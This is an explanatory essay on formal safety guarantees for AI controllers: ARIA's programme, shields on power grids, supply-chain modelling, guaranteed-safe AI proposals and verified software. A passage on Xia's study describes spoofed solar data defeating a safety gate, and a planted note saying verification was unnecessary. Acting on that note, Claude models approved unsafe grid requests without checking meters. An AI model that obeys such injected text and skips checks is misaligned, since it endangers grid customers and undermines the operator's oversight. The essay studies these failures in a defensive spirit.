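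The plan allows for checks on individual actions as well as proofs made in advance. Before each action, a verifier would have to show that a simple backup controller could very probably still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier failed or ran out of time, the backup would take over. The check on the previous action would already have shown that the backup could very probably restore safety from that point. In the water tank, the backup would shut off the inflow.

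Dalrymple expected the method to work only in some domains at first. A suitable domain had to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly understood its parts and could measure them, even if there were a great many. It also needed an existing controller to compare with the new one. ARIA funded nine British teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

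### What grid operators have to control

The supply of electricity has to match demand from moment to moment, or the grid's frequency drifts. Each power line can carry only a certain amount of power before it overheats. The voltage that reaches customers must stay close to its nominal value, within 5% in the United States. Breaking one limit can lead to breaking others, because when a line shuts down, its power flows onto neighbouring lines and may overload them.

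Grid operators cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep large safety margins. They run power stations at partial output, ready to make up a sudden shortfall, and keep fossil fuel plants available even when renewable power is plentiful. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, reports that Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. A learned controller might manage with smaller margins, but it might also fail in a combination of events that nobody tested. Dalrymple gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut the output of solar panels.

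SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project in the ARIA programme, concerns the small devices at the edge of the grid. Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, and slight changes in when they draw power could replace several large power plants. No control room could calculate and send instructions to all of them, so researchers have turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own learned controller. According to Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the industry has not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees.

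The project set out to write a series of increasingly large test problems, build software for training and comparing controllers, and extend that software to ARIA's workflow of models, certificates and checkers. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results so far: a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting the power their processors use, and a training method called GradMAP.

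In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 neural networks, one per home, on a standard simulated neighbourhood grid. Each network controls a battery, heat pump or small generator and uses only its own home's data. During training, software calculates the voltages across the neighbourhood, how far they exceed their limits and how much each device contributed. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the violations and the cost of running the homes. Training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and on new data the networks' costs and violations were among the lowest of the methods compared.

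This is a good engineering result, but not yet the kind that ARIA's plan called for. Training reduces violations in simulation but does not prove that none remain, so an operator gets no certificate to check. Adding a shield would be awkward because the devices do not communicate once they are in use. A thousand batteries that each draw 3 kilowatts add up to 3 megawatts, and a single battery may be unable to detect that the others are charging. A shield on each battery would have to allow for the worst possible behaviour from its neighbours, which would waste much of the flexibility that the project is meant to use.

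### Testing an action on a simulated grid

A shield is easier to build for a single controller that sees the whole network. Malik (2026) argues in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that penalties during training only discourage dangerous actions. A controller may still choose one in a situation it has never encountered, so something outside the controller has to block it.

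Malik's controller can disconnect one line, which sometimes helps by rerouting power, or leave the grid alone. Before an action takes effect, the shield simulates it for one time step and calculates every line's loading, meaning the power the line carries divided by its limit. If any loading would exceed 0.98, the shield blocks the action and the controller leaves the grid alone. In the full design, a higher-level learned policy chooses among broad strategies for the network's layout, and the shield checks the resulting actions.

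Malik trained the controllers on a small simulated grid, then tested them on the same grid with a line forced out of service. Malik also ran them on a much larger grid without further training. Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The table gives averages.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line out | one level, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
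| Small grid, line out | one level, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line out | two levels, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | one level, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | two levels, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | two levels, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line failure on the small grid, the shield more than tripled the survival time of the one-level controller. But in the same row of the table, the highest loading with the shield in place still averaged 1.14, well above the limit. This contradicts Malik, who describes safety as an invariant that the shield enforces whatever the controller does.

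For example, suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together supply a town that uses 120. Each carries 60 until one fails, and then the other carries 120, a loading of 1.2. Doing nothing leaves the overload in place, and disconnecting the second line blacks out the town. The shield can block the disconnection, but it has no safe action to replace it with. The proof for the water tank required that a safe action always exists and that every permitted action leads to a safe level. Malik's shield checks something like the second condition but relies on the first without checking it.

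The backup controller in ARIA's plan addresses this problem because the verifier would have to confirm before each action that recovery was still possible. In the case of the two lines, the operator would have to keep the town's demand at or below 100 megawatts in advance, or be able to cut it quickly. Keeping demand that low in advance is the kind of margin that learned controllers were supposed to reduce.

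The large-grid test does not show that the shield was needed, because the one-level controller without a shield also survived all 200 steps, with almost the same highest loading as the full design. Malik's conclusion that one-level learning is "insufficient" therefore rests on the small grid. The paper also shows signs of haste, such as a leftover instruction to replace two placeholder figures and conflicting descriptions of how the shield responds to a blocked action, once by searching for the nearest safe action and once by doing nothing.

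Malik acknowledges that the shield checks only one step ahead and could miss an overload that builds up slowly. The shield also relies on a simulator, which matched the grid perfectly in these experiments because the same simulator stood in for the grid. A real operator's simulation would use measurements and records that may be wrong.

### When the checker believes the same false data

In the experiments reported in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026), an agent asks permission for a group of solar panels to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A gate, which works like a shield, simulates the request and approves it if no voltage would exceed 1.05 times the nominal value. The agent and the gate depend on the same estimate of the grid's current state and the same wiring records. If these are wrong, the gate may approve a dangerous request for the same reason that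 the agent made it.

The estimate is easy to corrupt because a neighbourhood grid has few sensors. The operator relies on forecasts of household demand, which are typically wrong by about 30%, and on data reported by the solar systems, which are usually accurate to about 1%. Software that combines the two gives far more weight to the solar data. An attacker who controls the solar supplier's cloud service can therefore shift the estimate, and no other precise measurement contradicts the false data. Such an attack is a realistic concern because security researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three large solar equipment makers in 2025.

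Suppose the true voltage at one house is 1.042 and the request will raise it by 0.012, to an illegal 1.054. The attacker shifts the estimate to 1.036, so the gate predicts 1.048 and approves the request. Xia's remedy is to add the predicted rise to a reading from the house's electricity meter, which the attacker does not control. If the meter shows 1.041, the result is 1.053 and the gate refuses.

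Xia built a simulated grid with 26 solar power systems and kept its true state hidden from the agent and the gates. The study used 1,654 requests, all designed to end close to the voltage limit. The gates in the table also ran standard tests for bad data, which look for measurements that are inconsistent with each other.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
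|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95% | 3% |
| Simulation with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Simulation with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Simulation, plus asking the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| Simulation, plus four meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The attack on the first gate changed the reported solar voltages only slightly, with a median largest change of about half a percent, so the tests for bad data rarely detected it. Requesting the readings again from the same solar systems didn't help, because the attacker repeated the false values. A wider margin protected the grid only by rejecting most or all of the safe requests too.

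How the gate used the meter readings also mattered. When Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the grid's state, the false solar data largely outweighed them. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the gate using the improved estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the gate that checked the meters directly. The direct check is also easier to audit, because it consists of one addition and one comparison per meter.

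Independence was hard to achieve. The first version of the new gate took the current voltage from the meters but still used solar data to predict the rise. An attacker could report that the panels were already near full output, so the gate would expect almost no increase. Such attacks got 87% of unsafe requests past the gate. Xia changed the calculation to use the limits the operator itself had set for the panels, and the figure fell to 20%. The attacker in this test knew how the gate worked and which meters it would read.

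Honest mistakes in the records can also lead the gate to approve unsafe requests. Neighbourhood grids distribute power over three sets of wires, called phases, and records sometimes list a panel under the wrong one. The simulation then predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wires, and the meters may not reveal the error because their labels come from the same records. With this error present, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Checking the meters reduced this to 28%. Adding a trial step, in which the operator applies a quarter or half of the change and checks whether voltages respond as predicted, reduced it to 12%. An earlier gate that Xia discusses, TwinGridShield, released no unsafe actions by its own rule, but accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the records overstated line capacity by 20%.

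Xia also let three of Anthropic's Claude models propose the actions. The models had access to the meters and usually read them without being told. They caused no violations when given false data, even without a gate. But when the data included a note stating that verification was unnecessary, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in less useful places. A gate outside the model's control removed the violations that the note had caused. In a later test, the models could call the gate themselves and did in at least 93% of cases. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly approved.

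Xia simulated one neighbourhood and chose requests near the limit, where mistakes are most likely, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real grids would go wrong. Reading meters on demand takes minutes, so the method suits decisions about solar exports better than frequency control. The method also refuses 22% of safe requests near the limit, so some solar panel owners lose income because a meter reading was slightly off.

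After a voltage violation, an operator could produce a log showing that the agent recommended an action and an automatic gate approved it. Both may have relied on the same false reading, so the approval isn't necessarily independent evidence that the action was sound. A self-driving car's recording can mislead investigators in the same way, because it repeats the car's sensor errors. Xia's design records the source of each piece of data. If an approval depended on the solar supplier's data, the investigator can question the supplier, and if it depended on a phase label, the operator has to explain its records. Knowing the source doesn't establish motive, since a malicious change to a record can look exactly like a clerical error.

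### Ten steps on the chart, fifty in the building

Engineers know the equations that govern a power grid, even when their records of a particular grid are wrong. A supply chain has no such equations, because it runs on contracts, habits and decisions. As part of ARIA's programme, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

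In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says that company data are often messy and may omit the decisions that determine how a system works. Experienced staff carry much of this knowledge only in their heads. A process that looks like ten steps on a chart may have fifty steps, twenty branches and several policies for escalating problems. If each branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, the process could follow about a million routes instead of the one on the chart.

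HASH has built an editor for Petri nets, a kind of diagram that suits processes such as medicine supply chains. A Petri net shows stages as circles, which hold tokens representing things like batches of medicine. An event can move tokens from one circle to another only when every token it needs is present. For example, "ship the batch" might need one token for the finished batch and another for the quality department's approval. A verifier can explore every arrangement of tokens that the net allows and prove that no batch ships without approval.

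Suppose the staff ship urgent batches first and complete the approval the next morning. They didn't mention this to HASH's researchers because everyone at the company knows it. The net has no event for it, so the proof, though correct for the net, is false for the company. More computing power would not help, because the verifier can't find a route that the net leaves out. The researchers have to find someone who knows about it and ask the right question.

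An unrecorded delay can similarly undermine a numerical guarantee. Suppose a hospital uses 10 packs of a drug a day and reorders when it has 80 left. If delivery never takes more than 7 days, the stock never falls below 80 − 70 = 10, and a verifier can prove that the hospital doesn't run out. But if a temperature sensor in a lorry gives an odd reading, a quality manager might hold the shipment for 5 days while deciding whether the drug is still safe. If delivery then takes 12 days, the hospital has no stock for the last four days.

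A runtime monitor would detect that the seven-day assumption had failed, but only at the end of the seventh day, with one day's supply left. The water tank's monitor could shut off the inflow as soon as it detected the fault, but a hospital pharmacist can't produce medicine on demand, so an alarm helps only if another supplier can deliver the next day. A better monitor would detect the hold itself, but its designers would have to know that holds happen.

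The modellers could instead assume the worst, as the engineers could have assumed no outflow from the tank. If delivery may take up to 30 days, the hospital must reorder at 300 packs. The guarantee then covers the quality manager's decision without anyone having to model it. However, this approach requires nearly four times as much stock, some of which may expire, and the guarantee still fails if a factory closes for two months.

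Even agreeing on what words mean takes work. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's technology chief, recalls that people in the programme used "model" and "specification" for different things and took a while to notice. In a drug company, "released" might mean that the quality department has approved a batch or that the batch has left on a lorry. A proof that every released batch passed inspection is reassuring only if "released" means the batch has left, and a regulator reading the certificate may not know which meaning the modellers used.

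AI models could do some of the interviewing and drafting, but Vilkinsons warns that 99% accuracy is not good enough when a hospital might run out of a drug. If an AI has a 99% chance of describing each step correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 61% chance of describing a fifty-step process without error.

HASH's findings complicate Dalrymple's requirement that a domain be known in principle. A medicine supply chain might qualify because somebody knows each part of it, but no single person or database holds the whole. A guarantee about it therefore depends on dozens of people's accounts of their own work. For accountability, the model ought to record who supplied each account and when, just as the tank's documents should name the firm that vouched for the valve. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a HASH database that would help because it tracks where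 information came from and how it changed over time. However, staff may be less candid with the modellers about breaking the official procedure if they expect an investigator to read their accounts.

HASH is still testing its models with industrial partners, and neither it nor ARIA appears to have published a safety guarantee for a working supply chain. The evidence on unrecorded knowledge comes from a company that sells software for capturing it, but the evidence is plausible and matches what the French researchers found when they compared housing benefit law with how the agency applies it.

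### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had reserved £18 million for a research group that would train AI models to use the programme's mathematical tools, but it called off the competition for this money shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills without a dedicated programme. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. On hearing this, ARIA's technology chief suggested cancelling the competition at once.

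The £18 million went into the toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications, which would have followed the work on grids and supply chains. The existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

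In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change. The original plan also had a political aim. If the demonstrations succeeded, governments and companies might agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers of this kind. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely. ARIA adds that, contrary to a hope in the original plan, developers have made high-risk AI openly available. The programme has therefore turned from restricting powerful AI to helping society withstand it.

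The first target is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware that people use, from systems containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals, opened this work in May, and the accompanying funding notice specifies machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. The American research programme HACMS showed that formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, could withstand sustained attack, but larger systems required far more proof work. ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs much faster to produce.

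None of this shows that certified controllers for power grids are impossible. ARIA stopped before anybody had completed the planned demonstration, because its priorities and its forecast of AI progress had changed. But the new targets are also easier to model. A program's code defines exactly what the program does, barring hardware or compiler faults, whereas grid records may be years out of date.

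A formally verified firewall could still protect the grid indirectly, by keeping intruders out of an operator's network. This was Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025, meant for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure, many of which once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. It would not have stopped the attack that Xia studied, because the intruder controlled the solar supplier's own service, and even a perfectly secure connection would have delivered the false readings intact.

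Grids and medicine supply chains remain on Ammann's list of later applications. According to the thesis, a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible, but a different kind of certificate might be possible. Suppose *x* is the difference between the grid's frequency and its target, and the controller always keeps the next difference between −0.5*x* and 0.8*x*. Then *x*² shrinks by at least 36% at every step, since 0.8² = 0.64, so the frequency must settle at its target. This proof doesn't require simulating hours of operation. A quantity like *x*² that always shrinks is called a Lyapunov function. A real grid would need a far more complicated one. An AI could search for it and a simple checker could confirm that it shrinks, but the result would hold only for the grid in the model.

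### Who sets the limits, and who can trust the proof

As AI does more of the search for proofs, people's work shifts to the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann describes as what humans most need to audit. Ammann also asks how the people affected by a choice of acceptable risk can have a legitimate say in it. The 2024 plan had already proposed that groups of stakeholders deliberate about risks and decide whether each system should be deployed. The revised thesis treats how to do this as an open research question, and mentions formal bargaining as one way to combine conflicting preferences.

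A stricter limit on the yearly probability of a blackout means more reserve power and higher bills for everyone, while a looser one may endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. Xia's gate involves a similar choice between the risk of high voltage for all the customers on a line and lost income for the owners of solar panels. A verifier can calculate how one risk changes with the other, but a regulator or legislature must choose between them, and it needs to be able to read the specification to do so.

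Ammann also asks how a proof can be useful outside the organisation that made it. A proof's value depends on "the set of parties willing to act on it", and a regulator who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. In 2024, Dalrymple hoped that rival organisations or countries would one day check certificates from each other's AI systems.

If a supplier gives a grid operator a neural network and a certificate, the regulator can run a checker on the certificate without trusting the supplier. The regulator must also establish that the network in the control room is the one in the proof, and that the model in the proof describes this operator's grid. A digital fingerprint of the file, like the commitments Kroll and colleagues proposed for government decisions, can show that the network is the same if somebody inspects what is actually running,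 but it cannot show that the model fits the grid. Malik's controllers moved from a small grid to a large one without retraining, but a certificate for the small grid would not have applied to the large one, because it would have concerned the small grid's lines and limits.

Secrecy makes the problem harder, because the supplier may want to hide its network from competitors and the operator has good reason not to publish a detailed map of the grid. Ammann suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could let a regulator check a certificate without seeing the confidential parts. Hiding the network this way could work well, but hiding the world model would be risky. A regulator who knew only that some hidden set of assumptions implied safety could not ask whether the phase labels were right, or who had promised that deliveries never take more than seven days.

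## Proofs of safety for general-purpose AI and the objections to them

A grid controller has one job, and its operator can list many of the ways it might fail, but a general-purpose AI system may write software for one user and plan a laboratory experiment for the next. Proving such a system safe would require a specification of harm in general and a world model of almost everything the system could affect. Some researchers still want to make such proofs a condition for running powerful AI.

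### Running only what comes with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect somebody to misuse artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They also expect AGI to hack at least as well as the best human hackers. Training a model to behave well is then not enough, because anyone who obtains a copy can change it. But even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose using mathematics to control AI.

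Their plan has three steps. AI first discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do. AI then rewrites these as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a given specification. Finally, a global standard requires manufacturers to build powerful chips that run only this code. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be as short as 300 lines of Python, the length of one checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics.

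Suppose terrorists want to use AI to make and release a virus. Under the plan, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before doing anything. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug, but here the hardware would enforce the rule. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

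Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, so they want AI tools to extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which would generally be deployed instead of the network. The talk describes a toy case in which an automated tool produced a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. A language model would be far harder to convert. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI able to convert all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI, which some researchers would consider too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network.

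Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proofs of safety can guarantee control of AI. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

For a computer considered in isolation, this is right in principle. Somebody could check every state, and the list of checks would be the proof. But there may be far too many states to check, as with the aircraft networks, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. Whether anybody is harmed also depends on the world outside the computer, which the axioms have to describe. If the axioms leave out how a virus spreads, it may be impossible to prove that a safe system is safe, and if they describe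 it wrongly, there may be a proof that an unsafe system is safe.

### Grades of guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 others, combined this proposal with several related ones. The group included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does or, where neither is available, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing.

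Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the judgement of a group of people | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned model that generates causal models, tested against scientists' own | plain language that a black-box AI interprets | a standard set of tests |
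| 3 | causal models that experts fully audit | hand-written rules for limited properties | tests with randomised details |
| 4 | formally verified simplifications of physical laws | logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | automated search for failures, using only outputs |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts that AI writes and people audit | the same search, also using internal states |
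| 6 | – | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | a search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

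They consider only the top three levels of verifier strong enough. One system can mix levels, for instance by modelling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. But a high score on one part does not make up for a low score on another. For example, a level 10 proof based on a level 1 world model is readable, but it is about a simulator that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear plants. The developer would have to state every assumption behind its claim of safety, and the regulator or the public could reject any they found unacceptable. In Bovens's terms, the forum could then demand an answer without first having to find the fault itself.

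Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped engineers bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. This precedent supports requiring numbers from developers more strongly than it supports requiring proofs, because bridge engineers rely on estimates, safety margins and inspections of what they have built.

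### Proofs about symbols, harm in the world

Critics raised several objections in 2024. The most basic is that a proof is about symbols, and nobody has a complete description of the world in symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out errors in the computer's design, but not a short circuit or a failed parachute. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

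Some people who want strict limits on AI share this doubt. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No" and says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the real world works.

Safety proofs would need much better models of biology than exist today. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. But predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do to a human body is far beyond current science. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simplified cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Society is no easier to model. For example, a chatbot's developer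 cannot know whether a user will post an accurate answer somewhere it misleads people.

Even perfect equations would need accurate starting data. Mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from observations, with allowance for uncertainty.

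Another objection is that a safety proof applies to a design, and it can be hard to confirm that the actual system matches that design. A laboratory that buys a DNA synthesis machine could check the proof in seconds, but someone might have to take the machine apart to rule out a hidden component or manufacturing defect. A grid regulator can send an inspector to the control room, but a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system that runs it.

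Proving that an AI agent on the open internet will never damage somebody else's computer requires more knowledge than proving that the agent resists attack, because the proof must cover the other computer as well as the agent's own program. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered fault in a stranger's database, and a proof could rule this out only if the world model included the database and its faults.

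### Cautious models and narrower targets

The proponents reply that a world model can over-approximate, allowing for more possibilities than will really occur, as the water tank's model did for the outflow. It therefore need not predict exactly what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way. The model would list things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them.

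Over-approximation can give limits that are too loose to be useful. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1, and a verifier is computing limits for *x* − *x*. The simplest method treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track that both terms are the same number, but in a large neural network such errors can grow until the limits exclude nothing. A verifier that has to allow for everything a person might do could likewise forbid the AI to do anything useful.

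Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, illustrate caution in an AI agent with one that is helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field, but the message "passed" remains in the agent's context. A sound guard allows an action only if it is acceptable in every situation consistent with what the system has observed. If the system cannot detect whether Oma has edited the draft, the guard must block submission until somebody checks again. Cleverer reasoning would not remove the need for a better observation, because the edited and unedited cases look identical to the system, just as two very different workers looked identical to Robodebt. Alglave and Cousot's framework takes the passport rules and the policy as given and does not verify them.

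A world model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps in the model, then according to Dalrymple and colleagues the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a million, a thousand steps are safe with a probability of at least 99.9%, but if *ε* is one in a thousand, that minimum drops to 37%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on *ε*, which somebody has to estimate. Estimating it is hardest when the model omits something nobody has thought of.

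Dalrymple and colleagues make two further replies to the complaint that the world is too complex. The first is that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one working plan, while a verifier has to cover all of them. The second, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This helps to hold people to account, as the written assumption about the tank's valve did, though it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

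Omohundro also describes the narrower aim of securing the infrastructure that an AI might attack. Engineers would design software and hardware so that a specified kind of adversary could not, for example, extract a cryptographic key. Secure chips could then limit how much computing power an AI uses or control whether it can copy itself. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar targets, including chips that stop working after a set time and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

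Properties of software and hardware are much easier to specify than effects on the world. Checking whether a DNA sequence is on a banned list only requires comparing text, while checking whether it could harm anybody requires knowledge of biology. But a list protects only against the pathogens on it, and a secure synthesiser is of little use if terrorists can buy an insecure one. An AI could also do harm by persuading people, without breaking into any system. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software built by AI but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, and argues that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The UK programme that Dalrymple founded has moved its main effort to verified software and hardware.

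### A bet on an unpickable lock

A lock is about as narrow as a physical target can be. Many front doors can be opened with a "bump key", a key filed down so that tapping it with a mallet lets the lock turn. *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Goldhaber and Omohundro with the same title as Tegmark's talk, proposes, among other projects, a mechanical lock that provably resists such tricks.

A safety researcher who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, against the success of two projects, one of which was a formally verified lock that cannot be picked. A co-author of the paper took up the bet on the lock. Under the terms they discussed, the sceptic wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick one, with advance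 access to the design. The sceptic also wanted the design to allow at least a thousand different keys.

Six months later, the co-author put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. With less than a month left, no such lock seems to have appeared. This suggests a lack of effort more than it suggests that the lock is impossible, since apparently nobody has tried and failed. Still, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs verified sensors, drones and laboratory machines across the world, all far more complicated than a lock.

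### Verified software under attack

Software has a much better record. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe a project of the US defence research agency DARPA to protect vehicles from remote hacking. At the start, professional hackers took control of a small commercial quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Researchers then rewrote much of its software and proved three properties:

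- The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks.
- The quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The hackers received the new source code and design documents and had six weeks to break in wirelessly. They failed.

The next test is closer to the problem of opaque AI. The researchers used seL4, the verified operating system kernel, to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two parts. One part held the critical software, and the other ran unverified software for a camera. The hackers received full control of the second part. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but could not affect the flight or get out of their part. Boeing's unmanned helicopter, protected in the same way, also resisted six weeks of attacks.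 In a later test, neither a maintenance worker who loaded malware nor a camera that arrived with malware could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

The proof of separation would also hold for an AI model in the camera's place, even a malicious one, as with the water tank's controller. But the camera had no legitimate need to send persuasive messages to people or order chemicals. A general-purpose assistant is useful because some of its output is allowed out, and seL4 cannot detect whether a permitted message is harmful.

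The tests also excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Even with the proofs, jamming could stop valid messages from reaching the quadcopter, and its operator could fly it into a crowd.

When verified software fails, the fault often lies in an assumption behind the proof. Fisher and colleagues report that a testing tool called Csmith found 325 bugs in compilers for the C programming language. A few were in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only in a part that had not yet been verified and in its model of the hardware. In the verified part, Csmith found none of the errors it found in every other compiler, despite about six years of processor time. The developers have since verified the faulty part.

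In a similar, more recent case, AI agents wrote a proof that lean-zip, a data compression program, was correct. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report that a search with Anthropic's Claude then found two bugs after 105 million test runs, both in code the proof did not cover.

Headlines about formal verification can easily leave out such limits. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core" chips of its SP1 Hypercube system, which proves that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later had to explain, in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, that the project had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

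### When finding proofs becomes cheap

Proofs used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Its proof is about 480,000 lines long and took another eleven person-years. Fisher and colleagues considered it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software to this standard.

AI is making proofs easier to find. Finding a proof means searching through a huge number of possible texts, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the search becomes much easier if a prover can split the task. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices each leaves only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about two million. Language models are good at suggesting where to divide a problem, and a wrong suggestion does no harm because the checker rejects any proof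 that fails.

*Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports a benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying programs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of difficult open problems in mathematics, so the shortage of people who can write proofs is becoming a weaker objection to verified software.

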